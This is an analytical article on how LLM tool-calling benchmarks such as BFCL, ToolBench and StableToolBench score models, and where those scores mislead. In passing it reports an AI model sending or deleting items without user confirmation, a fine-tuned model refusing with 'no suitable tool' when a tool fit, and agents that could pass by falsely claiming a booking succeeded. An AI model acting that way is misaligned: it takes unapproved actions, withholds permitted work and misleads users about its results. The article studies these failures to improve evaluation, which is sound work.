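The first step can affect a score as much as the others. Kutschka and Geiger (2026), in *Notation Matters*, gave five open-weight models the same tool descriptions in different notations. Mistral-Small-24B scored 89% on a group of BFCL requests when the descriptions were in JSON, the usual format, and 53% when they were in TOON, a more compact one. It had to write its calls in JSON in both cases. When the models had to write their calls in the compact formats too, accuracy on requests for several calls fell to almost zero for most combinations of model and format, though the models may well have known which tools to call.

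BFCL sorts its single-turn requests into categories, which Kovalenko and Redchych (2026), in *Small Agents Should Know What Their Tools Do*, describe:

| Category | What the model should do |
|---|---|
| Simple | Call the one function on offer |
| Multiple | Choose one of several functions |
| Parallel | Call the same function several times |
| Parallel-multiple | Make several calls to different functions |
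| Irrelevance | Make no call, because no function fits |
| Relevance | Make a call, because a function does fit |

The irrelevance category exists because a benchmark in which every request needs a call would reward a model for always calling something. A model that never calls anything would get full marks on irrelevance and zero on the rest. Kovalenko and Redchych accidentally came close to building such a model when they fine-tuned a small model on public training data that contained many standard refusals, such as a reply that no suitable tool was available. The model completed over 99% of tasks like the ones it had trained on, but its accuracy on BFCL's author-written requests fell from 88.0% to 31.4%. A new model trained on the same data without the refusals scored 84.8%.

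### What "live" means in BFCL

BFCL reports "live" and "non-live" scores for single-turn requests. These labels refer to where the requests came from, not to whether the benchmark sends calls to the real service. Kovalenko and Redchych say that users contributed the live prompts and BFCL's developers wrote the non-live ones. They also list the live group among the parts of BFCL that run offline. Salesforce's *BFCL Audio*, a post co-written by BFCL's developers, describes the same group as thousands of APIs and prompts from hobbyists and companies, and confirms that AST matching scores the single-turn requests. A high live score therefore shows that a model handles requests from real users well, but not that its calls ran.

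Earlier versions of BFCL ran some single-turn calls. EvalScope, an evaluation toolkit, lists both direct execution and AST checks in its guide to the third version. Kovalenko and Redchych's account of the fourth version mentions only AST comparison for the author-written calls.

BFCL added the live requests in version 2, in August 2024, and longer conversations in version 3 a month later. It scores those conversations partly by checking the state of simulated services. Version 4 added web search, memory and tests of sensitivity to format. It dates from July 2025, according to G-REPA's *Gorilla*, a copy of the project's code repository, and Kovalenko and Redchych were still using it in October 2026. AST matching therefore decides only part of the overall score. According to PyPI's *Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard (BFCL)*, the evaluation program counts any category that a user hasn't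 run as zero in the summary scores. The overall score from a partial run is too low to compare with a published one, so it's safer to compare the separate group scores.

### Runs A to D

The table applies these rules to the four Roma runs, using the version of argument F1 that gives a wrong tool name no credit.

| Run | Exact string | Tool name | Argument F1 | AST matching | Right booking made? |
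|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Match | Match | 1.00 | Pass | Yes |
| B | No match | Match | 0.67 | Fail | No |
| C | No match | No match | 0.00 | Fail | Yes |
| D | Match | Match | 1.00 | Pass | No |

Run C is a false rejection. A list of acceptable values can allow for "7 pm" as well as "19:00", but not for a different set of calls. To pass run C, the reference would need a second complete answer with `find_slots` and `reserve_slot`. Preventing all such rejections would require listing every valid set of calls in advance.

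Runs A and D contain the same call, so no rule based only on the call can tell them apart. Whether run D is a false acceptance depends on the purpose of the score. Passing run D is fair if the score measures the model's ability to write calls, since the model made no error, but run D should fail if the score is supposed to show how often users get their table.

Some false acceptances come from the matching rule itself. BFCL's checker ignores spaces, underscores and full stops in text, so it treats "final report.pdf" and "final_report.pdf" as the same value. This is sensible for city names but wrong for filenames. In an example from Salesforce's post, a voice assistant tries to move "final report.pdf" and gets an error because the file is called "final_report.pdf". BFCL would catch this mistake in longer tasks like this one, where it checks the state of the files, but in a single-turn request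 it would accept the wrong name.

A call may also match the reference when the model shouldn't have made it yet. Kovalenko and Redchych tested a small model, Qwen3-4B, that scored 88.0% on BFCL's author-written requests. In 498 simulated office tasks, it sent or deleted something without the user's confirmation 94 times. An AST check compares the call with the reference and doesn't require the model to ask first. It can also penalise a model for asking, as API-Bank's accuracy does. For BFCL's audio version, its developers changed the rules so that a model could check the spelling of a name before acting, because penalising such questions "would encourage reckless tool calls".

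### Soft matching of text arguments

Lists of acceptable values work well for numbers, dates and fixed options, but badly for free text, such as a search query or the body of an email, because nobody can list every good wording. For searches, API-Bank avoids this problem by running them and comparing the results. A benchmark that can't run the call needs some measure of how similar two texts are.

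*CONFETTI* (Alkhouli, Margatina and colleagues, 2025) combines the two approaches. Its 109 human-written conversations include changes of mind and unclear goals. Its 86 APIs have no working code, only fixed outputs recorded in each conversation. For each of 506 turns that need a tool, the model sees the correct conversation so far and writes the next call. The scorer parses the call as BFCL does and compares numbers and other non-text values exactly. For text, it uses AlignScore, a model trained to rate how well one text supports another. Even with this softer rule for text, the best model in 2025, Amazon's Nova Pro, scored only 40.9%.

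*From Text to Voice* (Laskar, Fu and colleagues, 2026) later converted 313 of Confetti's requests to speech and compared how each model answered the spoken and written versions. The best score on speech was 70.4. When a model got the written request right and the spoken one wrong, it usually kept the structure of the call but got an argument value wrong. A soft matching rule for text values might count these errors as correct.

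Confetti accepts approximate matches for every text argument, but some text arguments need an exact match. In one of its example conversations, a search returns two flights on the same route, with itinerary numbers UX301321 and UX561234. These numbers are text, like a search query, but using the wrong one would book the passenger on the wrong flight. AlignScore might well rate them as different, though it was built to compare meaning and these codes have none. Salesforce's post gives the similar example of employer identification numbers, where one wrong digit makes the API call fail and there is "no room for 'close enough'". A benchmark could avoid this problem by marking each argument as exact or free text, instead of relying on its data type.

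Liang and colleagues' ROUGE-L threshold of 0.7 has the same weakness with identifiers. Readers can at least compare the resulting "Flexible Parameter Accuracy" with the strict version. They can't do this with Confetti, which gives only a single softened score.

MCPToolBench++, a benchmark of MCP tools that Kutschka and Geiger also used, checks tool names by AST matching and uses a language model to judge the arguments when exact comparison isn't enough. The judge can match differently worded search queries that mean the same thing, but it also introduces new failures. In one set of results, the scoring program couldn't parse the judge's verdict in about 3.6% of trials.

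### A team without access to the APIs

In *RE-GAINS & EnChAnT*, Girhepuje, Sajeev and colleagues (2024) had to choose a way to score calls to tools they couldn't run. They were working on a competition problem from the software company DevRev, which supplied tool descriptions and sample requests with solutions. Their systems write a whole chain of calls at once, with placeholders for results that don't exist yet.

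They rejected API-Bank's accuracy because it suits requests that need one tool, while theirs could need several. This is only partly fair. API-Bank's hardest level does need several tools, but its accuracy scores each call separately and doesn't show whether the whole chain is right. They rejected ToolBench's success rate because it requires running the APIs. They seem to have confused two benchmarks with that name. They cite Xu and colleagues, whose benchmark does use a success rate, but the number of tools they give, 3,451, comes from Qin and colleagues' benchmark. The objection holds for both, since both run calls. They also decided against AST matching because they had found a method they considered simpler.

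They instead used several measures. Three compare the tools in the model's chain with those in a reference solution: the share of the model's tools that are irrelevant, the share that are necessary, and the share of the necessary tools that are missing. The first two always add up to 1. A fourth is how often the arguments refer to things that don't exist. They also used BLEU and ROUGE-L to compare the whole chain of calls with the reference.

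The table shows some of the 2024 results. RAP and ControlLLM are prompting methods from earlier papers.

| System | Irrelevant tools | Missing tools | Invented values | ROUGE-L | Invalid JSON |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 with RAP prompt | 0.028 | 0.058 | 0.000 | 0.865 | 0.493 |
| RE-GAINS (GPT-3.5) | 0.039 | 0.164 | 0.003 | 0.772 | 0.014 |
| GPT-3.5 with ControlLLM prompt | 0.297 | 0.392 | 0.470 | 0.588 | 0.232 |
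| EnChAnT (OpenChat 3.5) | 0.305 | 0.345 | 0.010 | 0.552 | Not reported |

The measures agree on the two best systems but rank the other two differently. GPT-3.5 with the ControlLLM prompt has a higher ROUGE-L than EnChAnT, but its rate of invented values is 0.470, compared with 0.010 for EnChAnT. An invented customer number is one wrong word in a long solution, so it lowers ROUGE-L only slightly, but a real service would reject the call. Reporting invented values separately was a good decision, because the text scores alone would have put these two systems in the wrong order for anyone who wanted working calls.

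GPT-4's results also need caution. Girhepuje and colleagues produced their reference solutions with GPT-4, using the same RAP and ControlLLM methods plus human feedback, which gave a GPT-4 system an advantage on any measure of similarity to those references. GPT-4 also had by far the highest rate of invalid JSON in the table, 0.493. If this is a share of outputs, about half of the solutions from the system with the best ROUGE-L would not have run without repair. AST matching would have failed those outputs before comparing any arguments.

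## What does ToolBench's success rate count as success?

ToolBench's main score is the pass rate, the share of attempts that a language model judges to have passed. Many attempts pass because the model completed the task, but others pass because the judge decides the task was impossible, for example when every tool returned an error and the model told the user so. A 60% pass rate therefore doesn't mean that 60% of users would have got what they asked for. ToolBench also has a win rate, which compares attempts in pairs. The unrelated ToolBench by Xu and colleagues uses a "success rate" that mostly depends on what the model's calls return or change.

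### Real services, invented requests

Qin and colleagues tested 53,190 APIs from the RapidAPI marketplace and removed those that failed, responded slowly, or returned error messages or raw web code. The remaining 16,464 APIs belong to 3,451 "tools", ToolBench's term for services that may each offer several APIs. A hotel service, for instance, might have one API that lists properties and another that gives the details of a single property.

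Qin and colleagues picked a few APIs, gave ChatGPT their documentation and prompted it to write requests that would need them. One example in the prompt describes a user who wants to name a newborn cat after Kobe and throw a party for it, and so needs cat facts, basketball news and a hotel in Houston. The prompt also told ChatGPT to make up details such as addresses and company names. A real service may have no record of a made-up address, which probably explains some of the requests that ToolBench's judge later labels impossible.

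The test set has 1,100 requests in six groups. The groups differ in whether a request needs one service or several, and whether the services were new to models trained on ToolBench's data. In most of the 2023 results, each model received the APIs that ChatGPT had been given when writing the request, so the model didn't have to search for them.

ToolBench's test requests have no reference calls because APIs on RapidAPI change, and a call that works one month may fail or return something else the next. A request can also have many valid solutions, since several weather services could forecast tomorrow's rain. API-Bank's method would reject most of these solutions. ToolBench instead uses ToolEval, an evaluator that prompts ChatGPT to judge the whole attempt.

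An attempt ends when the model calls one of two special functions, "Finish with Final Answer" or "Finish by Giving Up". How it gets there depends on the search method. With ReACT, the model reasons, makes a call, reads the result and continues along a single path. With DFSDT (depth-first search-based decision tree), it can abandon a path that isn't working and go back to try another. Published results usually list each model once with each method.

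### Ten rules, six ways to pass

ToolEval's judge first classifies the request as solvable or unsolvable. A request is solvable if, for example, at least one available API might help, and unsolvable if all the APIs are irrelevant or the request contains invalid information, such as a bad email address. The verdict then depends on how the attempt ended.

| Request | How the attempt ends | Verdict |
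|---|---|---|
| Solvable | The final answer completely resolves the request | Pass |
| Solvable | The model tried all the APIs and got no valid information, and its final answer is a refusal or doesn't resolve the request | Pass |
| Solvable | The APIs gave valid information, but the final answer is a refusal or incomplete | Fail |
| Solvable | The judge can't tell from the final answer whether the model resolved the request | Unsure |
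| Solvable | The model gives up after trying all the APIs extensively and getting nothing helpful | Pass |
| Solvable | The model gives up after calling only a few APIs, or after getting valid information | Fail |
| Unsolvable | The final answer resolves the request after all | Pass |
| Unsolvable | The final answer is a refusal | Pass |
| Unsolvable | The final answer falsely claims success | Fail |
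| Unsolvable | The model gives up | Pass |

Six of the ten outcomes count as passes, but the user gets what they asked for in only two of those. ChatGPT judges each attempt at least four times, and the majority verdict is used.

One can reasonably argue for passing the other four, since an outage isn't the model's fault. But the resulting score measures how well the model responded to the circumstances, and it is easy to mistake for a completion rate.

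Run D's request was solvable in principle, because `book_table` was the right tool. The run still passes, because the model tried the only API on offer before it refused with an apology. Runs A and C pass because they made the right booking, and run B fails because it booked the wrong hour. The pass rate is 75%, although only two of the four runs got the user a table at 7 pm.

The verdict on run D also depends on details that the user wouldn't notice. If the app had also offered `find_slots`, the same apology would no longer qualify, because the model would have left an API untried. If the model had called "Finish by Giving Up" after its single failed call, the judge would have had to decide whether one call counts as trying "extensively".

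The rules also have a gap, because they fail a false claim of success only when the request is unsolvable. If the model in run D had replied "Your table for two at Roma is booked for 7 pm", no rule would cover it directly. Unless the judge detected that the booking never happened, the answer would seem to resolve the request completely.

### How one attempt beats another

The pass rate gives a bare answer and an excellent one the same credit, so Qin and colleagues added the win rate. It compares each attempt with a baseline, ChatGPT with ReACT, on the same request. If one attempt passed and the other failed, the one that passed wins. If both passed or both failed, ChatGPT chooses between them using six criteria:

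1. **Information richness:** the final answer contains more of the information that the request needs.
2. **Factuality:** it describes more accurately what the model did and what failed.
3. **Reasoning:** if the request remains unresolved, it gives a more detailed and accurate reason.
4. **Milestones:** the attempt reached more intermediate goals.
5. **Exploration:** it tried more of the APIs that might have helped.
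6. **Cost:** if both attempts used the same number of APIs, the one with fewer repeated calls is better.

The criteria are no more tied to completing the task than the pass rules are. Runs A and C both pass and leave Roma with the same booking. Run C used two APIs and gave a fuller reply, so it would probably win, although a user might well prefer run A's quicker route. Qin and colleagues found that human experts often disagreed too, with some preferring a short path to the answer and others preferring one that checked the information against several APIs.

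Run D would automatically beat run B, because only run D passed. This is defensible, since a user who knows there is no booking can phone the restaurant, while run B leaves them with a table at the wrong time. But it means an attempt can win without booking anything.

### The results of 2023

The models in this table are long out of date, but the table shows how far apart the two scores can be. Each figure is an average over the six groups of requests, and a tie counts as half a win.

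| Model | Search method | Pass rate | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | DFSDT | 71.1 | 70.4 |
| ToolLLaMA | DFSDT | 66.7 | 60.0 |
| ChatGPT | DFSDT | 64.8 | 64.3 |
| GPT-4 | ReACT | 57.2 | 64.4 |
| ChatGPT | ReACT | 40.2 | Baseline |
| ToolLLaMA | ReACT | 29.0 | 47.0 |
| Claude-2 | DFSDT | 22.6 | 43.5 |
| Claude-2 | ReACT | 6.8 | 34.4 |

ToolLLaMA is a seven-billion-parameter model that Qin and colleagues trained on 126,486 solutions found by ChatGPT. With DFSDT, it passed slightly more often than ChatGPT but won less often. The difference in pass rate is about 20 of the 1,100 requests, which could easily be chance. GPT-4 with ReACT and ChatGPT with DFSDT had almost the same win rate, but ChatGPT's pass rate was 7.6 points higher.

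Claude-2 with ReACT passed only 6.8% of the time but had a win rate of 34.4%. Before Qin and colleagues split the ties, it had won 30.7% of its comparisons outright. At most 6.8 of those points came from attempts that passed, so at least 23.9 points, more than three quarters of its wins, must have come from requests that both models failed. A win can therefore mean only that a model's failed attempt was better than the other's, which is useful to know but doesn't show that the model completed the user's task.

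### Passing by having the wrong tools

Because unsolvable requests usually count as passes, anything that makes a request look unsolvable can raise the score. Du, Wei and Zhang (2024), in *AnyTool*, wrote the pass rate as

pass rate = (unsolvable + solved) / (unsolvable + solved + unsolved)

and tested it by choosing the available APIs for each request at random. The judge, here GPT-4, labelled nearly all the requests unsolvable, and the pass rate was 99.0%. By this formula, a system that searched for tools and always found useless ones would beat every model in the 2023 table.

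That result casts some doubt on Qin and colleagues' 2023 conclusion that a search program often found better APIs for ToolLLaMA than the intended ones. ToolLLaMA's pass rate was slightly higher with the program's APIs (67.3) than with the intended ones (66.7), but the program may also have raised the pass rate by finding worse APIs, which would make more requests look unsolvable. The difference is too small to settle the question, and the win rate also favoured the search program, 63.1 to 60.0.

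Du and colleagues removed the unsolvable requests by hand and scored the rest as solved / (solved + unsolved). ToolLLaMA with DFSDT then scored 25.6 using the intended APIs and 22.9 using the search program, which reversed the earlier order. The fall from 66.7 to 25.6 can't all be due to the formula, because the set of requests, the judge and the state of the APIs had also changed. *EcoAct* (2024) adopted the same correction for the same reason.

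### The same tasks, scored six times

In *StableToolBench*, Guo, Cheng and colleagues (February 2024) found the same problem without changing the available APIs. They ran GPT-3.5 on one group of 200 requests, three times with DFSDT and three times with the single-path method, which they call chain of thought. A GPT-3.5 model was also the judge.

| Run | Requests labelled unsolvable | Answers labelled solved | Pass rate |
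|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of thought, run 1 | 23 | 19 | 33.0 |
| Chain of thought, run 2 | 29 | 16 | 31.5 |
| Chain of thought, run 3 | 40 | 20 | 37.5 |
| DFSDT, run 1 | 68 | 17 | 50.5 |
| DFSDT, run 2 | 59 | 20 | 46.5 |
| DFSDT, run 3 | 54 | 22 | 55.0 |

In run 1, DFSDT solved two fewer requests than chain of thought but had a pass rate 17.5 points higher. The judge labelled 45 more of the 200 requests unsolvable for DFSDT than for chain of thought, which adds 22.5 points to the pass rate, more than the gap between the methods. Averaged over three runs, DFSDT solved 9.8% of the requests and had a pass rate of 50.7%, while chain of thought solved 9.2% and had a pass rate of 34.0%.

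All six runs used the same requests, so the number labeled unsolvable should have been the same each time. The judge instead labeled more requests unsolvable in every DFSDT run than in any chain-of-thought run. A weak judge's labels might vary by chance, but something about the DFSDT runs probably caused this consistent difference.

The win rate didn't follow the pass rate either. Guo and colleagues compared every run with the first chain-of-thought run. The second DFSDT run's pass rate was 13.5 points higher than that baseline's, but its win rate was 48.0, slightly below even.

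Guo and colleagues describe a looser procedure than the rules above. An unsolvable request passes whatever the answer is, even if the model invented a success, and the outcome is partly random where the judge is unsure. Even under this procedure, the counts explain why the pass rates differ but don't reproduce them exactly. In the first chain-of-thought run, the judge was unsure about 9 requests and 11 answers. If all of those had become passes, there would have been at most 62 passes in 200, or 31%, but the published rate is 33%.

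Very few requests were solved, partly because more than half of ToolBench's APIs had stopped working by then. DFSDT may therefore have had few working solutions to find. It did help once Guo and colleagues had replaced the missing services with stored and simulated responses.

### A fixed set of solvable tasks

To fix this, Guo and colleagues decided once, before testing any model, which requests were solvable. They had GPT-4, Gemini Pro and Claude 2 label each of the 1,100 requests and kept 765. In their paper they say that "more than two" of the three models must agree, which would mean all three, but on the project's web page they describe a majority vote. They kept 163 of 200 requests in one single-service group, but only 106 of 200 in one of the groups that need several services.

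The solvable pass rate covers only the answers to these 765 requests, so a model can't gain from a request that looks impossible. An apology like run D's should no longer pass. The solvable win rate gives the win to a solved answer over an unsolved one and leaves all other pairs to the judge. GPT-4 Turbo replaced GPT-3.5 as the judge for both scores. The results for DFSDT, from May 2024, are also history now:

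| Model | Solvable pass rate | Solvable win rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo (June 2023 version) | 63.0 | 64.7 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 60.6 | 70.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | 58.5 | 64.7 |
| ToolLLaMA | 46.6 | 47.7 |

ToolLLaMA was slightly ahead of ChatGPT on the original pass rate but 16 points behind on the new test. The APIs and the judge had also changed, so the old rules may not be the only reason for the reversal, but the 2023 claim that ToolLLaMA was nearly as good as ChatGPT doesn't hold on the new test. DFSDT kept its advantage over chain of thought, with GPT-3.5 Turbo scoring 63.0 using DFSDT and 46.6 using chain of thought.

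Even with the tasks fixed, the pass rate and win rate favor different models. GPT-3.5 Turbo has the highest pass rate in the table, and GPT-4 Turbo has the highest win rate by more than five points. These results don't contradict each other, because the pass rate depends on whether an answer is good enough, while the win rate also depends on how good it is. But if a paper reports only one of these scores, the choice of score can still determine which model ranks first.

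### What is an "unsure" answer worth?

The solvable pass rate still has a middle category. Guo and colleagues write that the judge labels answers "Solved, Unsolved, or Unsure", which "respectively contribute scores of 1, 0.5, and 0". Read literally, an unsolved answer gets half a point and an unsure one gets nothing. The project's web page has the same wording.

This is almost certainly a slip, and unsure answers earn the half point. Guo and colleagues describe the score as the old pass rate with only solvable tasks. Under the old pass rate, an unsolved answer failed and an unsure one passed or failed at random, which averages half a point if both outcomes are equally likely.

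The published scores also make the literal reading very unlikely. ToolLLaMA with chain of thought scored 25.2 on one group of requests. If unsolved answers earned half a point, a score that low would require the judge to have marked at least half of the answers unsure. The February runs used a different judge, which marked 5% to 11% of answers unsure. Under the literal reading, a model that solved nothing could also score 50, above ToolLLaMA's average of 46.6 with DFSDT.

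The effect of the half point depends on which answers the judge labels unsure. *CodeTool* (2025) rewrote the judge's prompt to make the labels more stable. Under the new prompt, an answer with nothing helpful in it is unsolved, and an answer that resolves only part of the request is unsure. The half point then works as partial credit, which is sensible, but a score of 50 could come from solving half the requests or from partly solving all of them.

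### How newer papers use these scores

The 765 tasks are still in use. *ParaTool* (Yu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) reports a pass rate on them for a method that stores knowledge about tools in a model's parameters.

Solvable win rates from different papers may not be comparable, because the way ties are counted can change the rate substantially. *Robust and Efficient Tool Orchestration via Layered Execution Structures with Reflective Correction* (2026) counts each tie against GPT-3.5 as half a win and also publishes the raw counts. Over the 765 tasks, LLaMA-3.1-8B has 223 wins and 84 ties, so its win rate is 29.2% without the ties and 34.6% with them. ToolLLaMA has 421 wins and only one tie, which barely changes its rate. Guo and colleagues describe the judge's choice as a win-or-lose decision and don't mention ties.

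Not all of the 765 tasks are actually solvable, either. *CodeTool* filtered them again, partly because some APIs needed different parameters from those in their documentation, so a model that followed the documentation correctly would have failed.

*StableToolBench-MirrorAPI* (2025) keeps the solvable pass rate and adds a score called Final Answer Completeness. Its judge is given only the request and the final answer, on the grounds that users care more about the answer than about how the model found it. But an answer to a question about the weather is useful only if it is true, and the judge has no tool results to check it against. For the Roma request, the judge could not distinguish run C's correct reply from the same words after a failed booking.

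### Success in the other ToolBench

Xu and colleagues run the model's calls and check the outcome with a separate rule for each of their eight pieces of software, without using a language model as a judge. Their test cases include reference calls, but the model can usually make different ones if the result is right.

| Software | What Xu and colleagues check |
|---|---|
| OpenWeather | The model's call gets exactly the same response as the reference call |
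| The Cat API (cat pictures) | The same, except that a call to delete a favourite must match the reference word for word |
| Home Search | The search runs, and its criteria are compared with the reference's using F1 |
| Trip Booking | All required calls are there in a valid order, and no optional criterion is missing |
| Google Sheets | Every cell has the expected value and format |
| VirtualHome (household chores) | The actions can run, and their order is compared with a reference |
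| WebShop | The model buys a product that earns a positive reward within 25 steps |
| Tabletop (a simulated robot arm) | Every object ends up close to its target position |

The weather rule handles changing data by fetching the correct temperature with a reference call to the same service, so nobody has to store it. The two responses should match if the calls run close together. This method doesn't work for deleting a favourite picture in the Cat API, because the model's identical call would fail once the reference call had deleted the picture. Xu and colleagues compare the text of the two calls instead. A live booking service would have a similar problem, because running both calls could book two tables.

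Google Sheets and Tabletop have the strictest checks of the result itself. The same kind of check on Roma's list of bookings would pass runs A and C and fail runs B and D. It would differ from ToolEval only on run D, where it would count the missing table as a failure whether or not the model was to blame.

VirtualHome has no success rate. It scores whether an action sequence can run and how much it overlaps with a reference solution, and the two scores show why it isn't enough for a call to run. Without examples in the prompt, 78% of the action sequences from LLaMA-30B, an open model from 2023, could run, but their overlap with the reference solutions was 0.3%. For GPT-4, the figures were 41% and 8%. LLaMA-30B was better at producing valid actions but much worse at choosing ones relevant to the chore.

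Xu and colleagues also score only one output per request, with random sampling turned off, because in practice an action can happen only once. ToolBench's DFSDT lets a model back out of a failed path and try another. Backing out is harmless when the calls only look things up, but if the model abandons a path after calling `book_table`, it may already have made a reservation at Roma.

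## Why is running real APIs for scoring often impossible?

Live execution means sending a model's calls to the real outside service during scoring. This removes the need to list every acceptable call in advance, but a fair comparison requires testing every model on the same services in the same condition, which outside services rarely allow. They may require keys or payment, shut down, return different answers from day to day, or carry out irreversible actions. Some are closed to anyone outside the company that owns them. Live testing can still work if researchers choose their tools carefully, which so far has mostly meant free tools that look things up.

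### Keys and closed systems

Many services respond only to callers with an API key, a code that identifies a registered user. A benchmark may need a key for every service it calls, and anyone who repeats the test needs their own set. NVIDIA's *BFCL Evaluations*, a guide to running the Berkeley leaderboard's tests, requires at least four keys for the tests that call outside APIs. The keys are for the RapidAPI marketplace, exchange rates, film data and geocoding, which turns addresses into map coordinates.

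Mo, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *LiveMCPBench*, tried to assemble a large set of MCP servers that anyone could run without keys. They started with 5,588 server configurations from an online marketplace, most of which needed a proprietary key or an account with another service. After removing those and discarding low-quality servers by hand, they had 70 left. Three of the four earlier MCP collections they compared with theirs also need extra keys.

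Some owners don't offer access to their APIs at all, as Girhepuje and colleagues found with DevRev's tools. The Berkeley leaderboard can still score calls to such APIs because AST matching needs only a function's description. A company can submit a request about an internal system to Patil and colleagues without opening that system to anyone, but nobody outside the company can then check whether a matching call would have worked.

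### Fees and rate limits

A rate limit caps how many calls a user may make in a given period, and even a small benchmark makes many calls. LiveMCPBench has only 95 tasks, but the figures Mo and colleagues give for their 12 models add up to about 4,000 tool calls in a single pass.

Models also differ in how many calls they make, so a limit can affect some more than others. DeepSeek-V3 averaged 1.29 calls per task and GPT-5 averaged 7.24, or roughly 120 and 690 calls over the whole benchmark. If each model had made all its calls in one day to a service with a daily limit of 500, DeepSeek-V3 would have stayed under the limit, but GPT-5 would have lost access before finishing. GPT-5's score would then have depended partly on the service's pricing.

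Fees also grow with the number of calls. By 12 February 2024, Guo and colleagues had collected 255,828 API responses from their own experiments on ToolBench's tasks. At one cent per response, these would have cost about $2,600, not counting the cost of running the models.

Researchers can avoid a provider's fees by hosting the tools themselves, but hosting also costs money. HuggingGPT, a 2023 system, uses machine-learning models as its tools. These tools can be run, but the system's benchmark doesn't score their output, which Wang and colleagues attribute to the cost of hosting and running them.

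### The audit of ToolBench

When Qin and colleagues built ToolBench from live APIs in 2023, they tested each one and kept only the 16,464 that worked well. By early 2024, Guo and colleagues could get successful responses from fewer than half of them.

They had GPT-4 Turbo read each API's documentation and write a call, then sent the calls using the key that ToolBench supplies to its users. A program sorted the responses by keywords such as "unauthorized" or "not found". Of the APIs, 44.4% responded successfully, 6.4% refused authorisation and 49.2% were "not available", a group that covers several kinds of failure listed separately in the table.

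| Result of the call | Number of APIs | Share of all 16,464 |
|---|---|---|
| Success | 7,311 | 44.4% |
| Not available: parsing error | 4,247 | 25.8% |
| Not available: no connection | 2,426 | 14.7% |
| Not available: parameters changed | 591 | 3.6% |
| Not available: not found | 583 | 3.5% |
| Not available: other | 248 | 1.5% |
| Not authorised | 1,058 | 6.4% |

Parsing errors make up a little over 52% of the unavailable group. They came from mistakes in how ToolBench had processed its local copy of the documentation, not from the services, and Guo and colleagues later fixed them. Mo and colleagues cite the audit as showing that 55.6% of ToolBench's APIs "are no longer available", but that claim is too strong because the figure includes these errors and the APIs that refused authorisation.

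A fairer reading is that about 30% of the APIs failed for other reasons, and nobody knows how many of the 4,247 would have responded to a properly formed call. If all of them had, about 70% of the collection would have been working.

Even the 30% is uncertain, because the keyword sorting is crude. Any error that mentions a "parameter" counts as a change to the API's parameters, although GPT-4 Turbo might have written a bad call. Messages about rate limits and timeouts count as failed connections, so some of those 2,426 services may have been working but unable to accept so many calls from one shared key. Still, a researcher running ToolBench at the time would have hit the same errors, whatever their cause.

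### What failing services do to the scores

Guo and colleagues also reran four of the original tests with the same models and settings, on the 200 requests they had used to study ToolBench's judge. All the figures are pass rates.

| Model and search method | Published in 2023 | Reproduced |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, chain of thought | 41.5 | 35.2 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo, DFSDT | 54.5 | 53.2 |
| ToolLLaMA, chain of thought | 25.0 | 15.0 |
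| ToolLLaMA, DFSDT | 57.0 | 34.0 |

With DFSDT, ToolLLaMA had been slightly ahead of GPT-3.5 Turbo. In the rerun, it was 19 points behind, even though the models, requests, settings and metric were the same.

Guo and colleagues report a 32.5% drop for the first row, but the scores beside it, 41.5 and 35.2, give a drop of 15.2%. The reproduced score would have to be 28.0 for a 32.5% drop. The error is probably in the percentage rather than the score, since their three other chain-of-thought runs on these requests scored between 31.5 and 37.5.

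The three repeated DFSDT runs with GPT-3.5 Turbo scored between 46.5 and 55.0, so variation between runs could explain both the 1.3-point drop and the 6.3-point drop for chain of thought. ToolLLaMA's 23-point drop is too large to explain this way unless its scores vary far more than GPT-3.5 Turbo's.

It's harder to say how much of the drop in ToolLLaMA's score came from dead services, because the judge was an OpenAI model that may have changed too. Since unsolvable requests usually pass, a broken service can also make one model fail and another pass, which may be why the score of GPT-3.5 Turbo with DFSDT barely changed.

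To isolate the effect of failing services, Guo and colleagues randomly switched off 0%, 10%, 20% or 50% of the tools that had worked in the audit. A model that called one of these disabled tools got an error message to the effect that the API had returned nothing useful. They scored the answers with the solvable pass rate, averaged over three rounds of judging. The pass rate fell considerably as more tools were switched off. Since nothing else had changed, the failing services must have caused the fall.

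In a similar test across all six groups of requests, Guo and colleagues' virtual API server responded in place of the missing tools. The score for GPT-4 with DFSDT stayed between 69.7 and 71.4, even with half of the tools down.

A benchmark on live services measures both the model and the state of the services. If two papers test two models six months apart, the difference between their scores may come from the models or from changes in the services.

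### Answers that change

Even a service that works perfectly can be hard to score against, because its correct answers can change. Wang and colleagues give the example of a weather tool that returns "sunny" today and "cloudy" tomorrow. A stored reference answer of "sunny" would be out of date within a day, and a model that correctly reported clouds would be marked wrong.

One suggestion is to run the model's calls and the reference calls at the same time and compare the results, as Xu and colleagues had already done for OpenWeather. Even for lookups, this doubles the number of calls, and ToolBench's test requests have no reference calls to run.

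Even when scoring compares fresh results, the test's difficulty can change from day to day. Suppose a user wants the cheapest train to Brussels tomorrow. On a normal day, the model has to compare a dozen fares, but during a strike there may be only one train, and any model that finds the timetable gets the answer right. Two models tested in different weeks would therefore have taken slightly different tests, even if each was scored correctly.

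### Actions that nobody can undo

Every test of an action tool changes something in the world. If ten models each attempted the Roma request three times on a live booking service and always succeeded, Roma would have 30 fake reservations for two. It would also be a bad test, because once the restaurant was full, the service would return no available tables to the next model, and that model's score would depend on which models had gone before it. API-Bank avoids this by restoring its local databases before every dialogue, but nobody can reset a real restaurant's bookings this way.

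Cancelling the bookings afterwards would help, but other customers might have been turned away in the meantime. In April 2024, Patil and colleagues released GoEx, a program that tries to make real actions safer. It has an "undo" function to reverse actions and "damage confinement" to limit the harm from unintended ones. It needs both because some actions can't be reversed. A program can delete a calendar entry it has just created, but it can't undo an email that someone has read. For such actions, the only protection is to limit beforehand what the model can do.

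Most researchers prefer to test actions in a simulation. This let Kovalenko and Redchych count unconfirmed messages and deletions without harming anyone. Zhu and colleagues could make a refund's status ambiguous only because they controlled the refund system, and a real payment company would be unlikely to let them do that.

### How many benchmarks run their tools?

In their 2024 survey, Wang and colleagues compared nine benchmarks built from collections of APIs and found that five didn't support running the tools: ToolAlpaca, MetaTool, Gorilla's APIBench, HuggingGPT and Task Bench. They attribute this to the cost of hosting many APIs, the risk of failures, and outputs that change.

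The other four were ToolQA, API-Bank and the two ToolBenches. But a benchmark can be executable without calling live APIs. API-Bank runs its calls on local databases, and some of the software in Xu and colleagues' benchmark is simulated. Qin and colleagues' ToolBench, the only one of the nine that relied on thousands of outside services, was the one that decayed.

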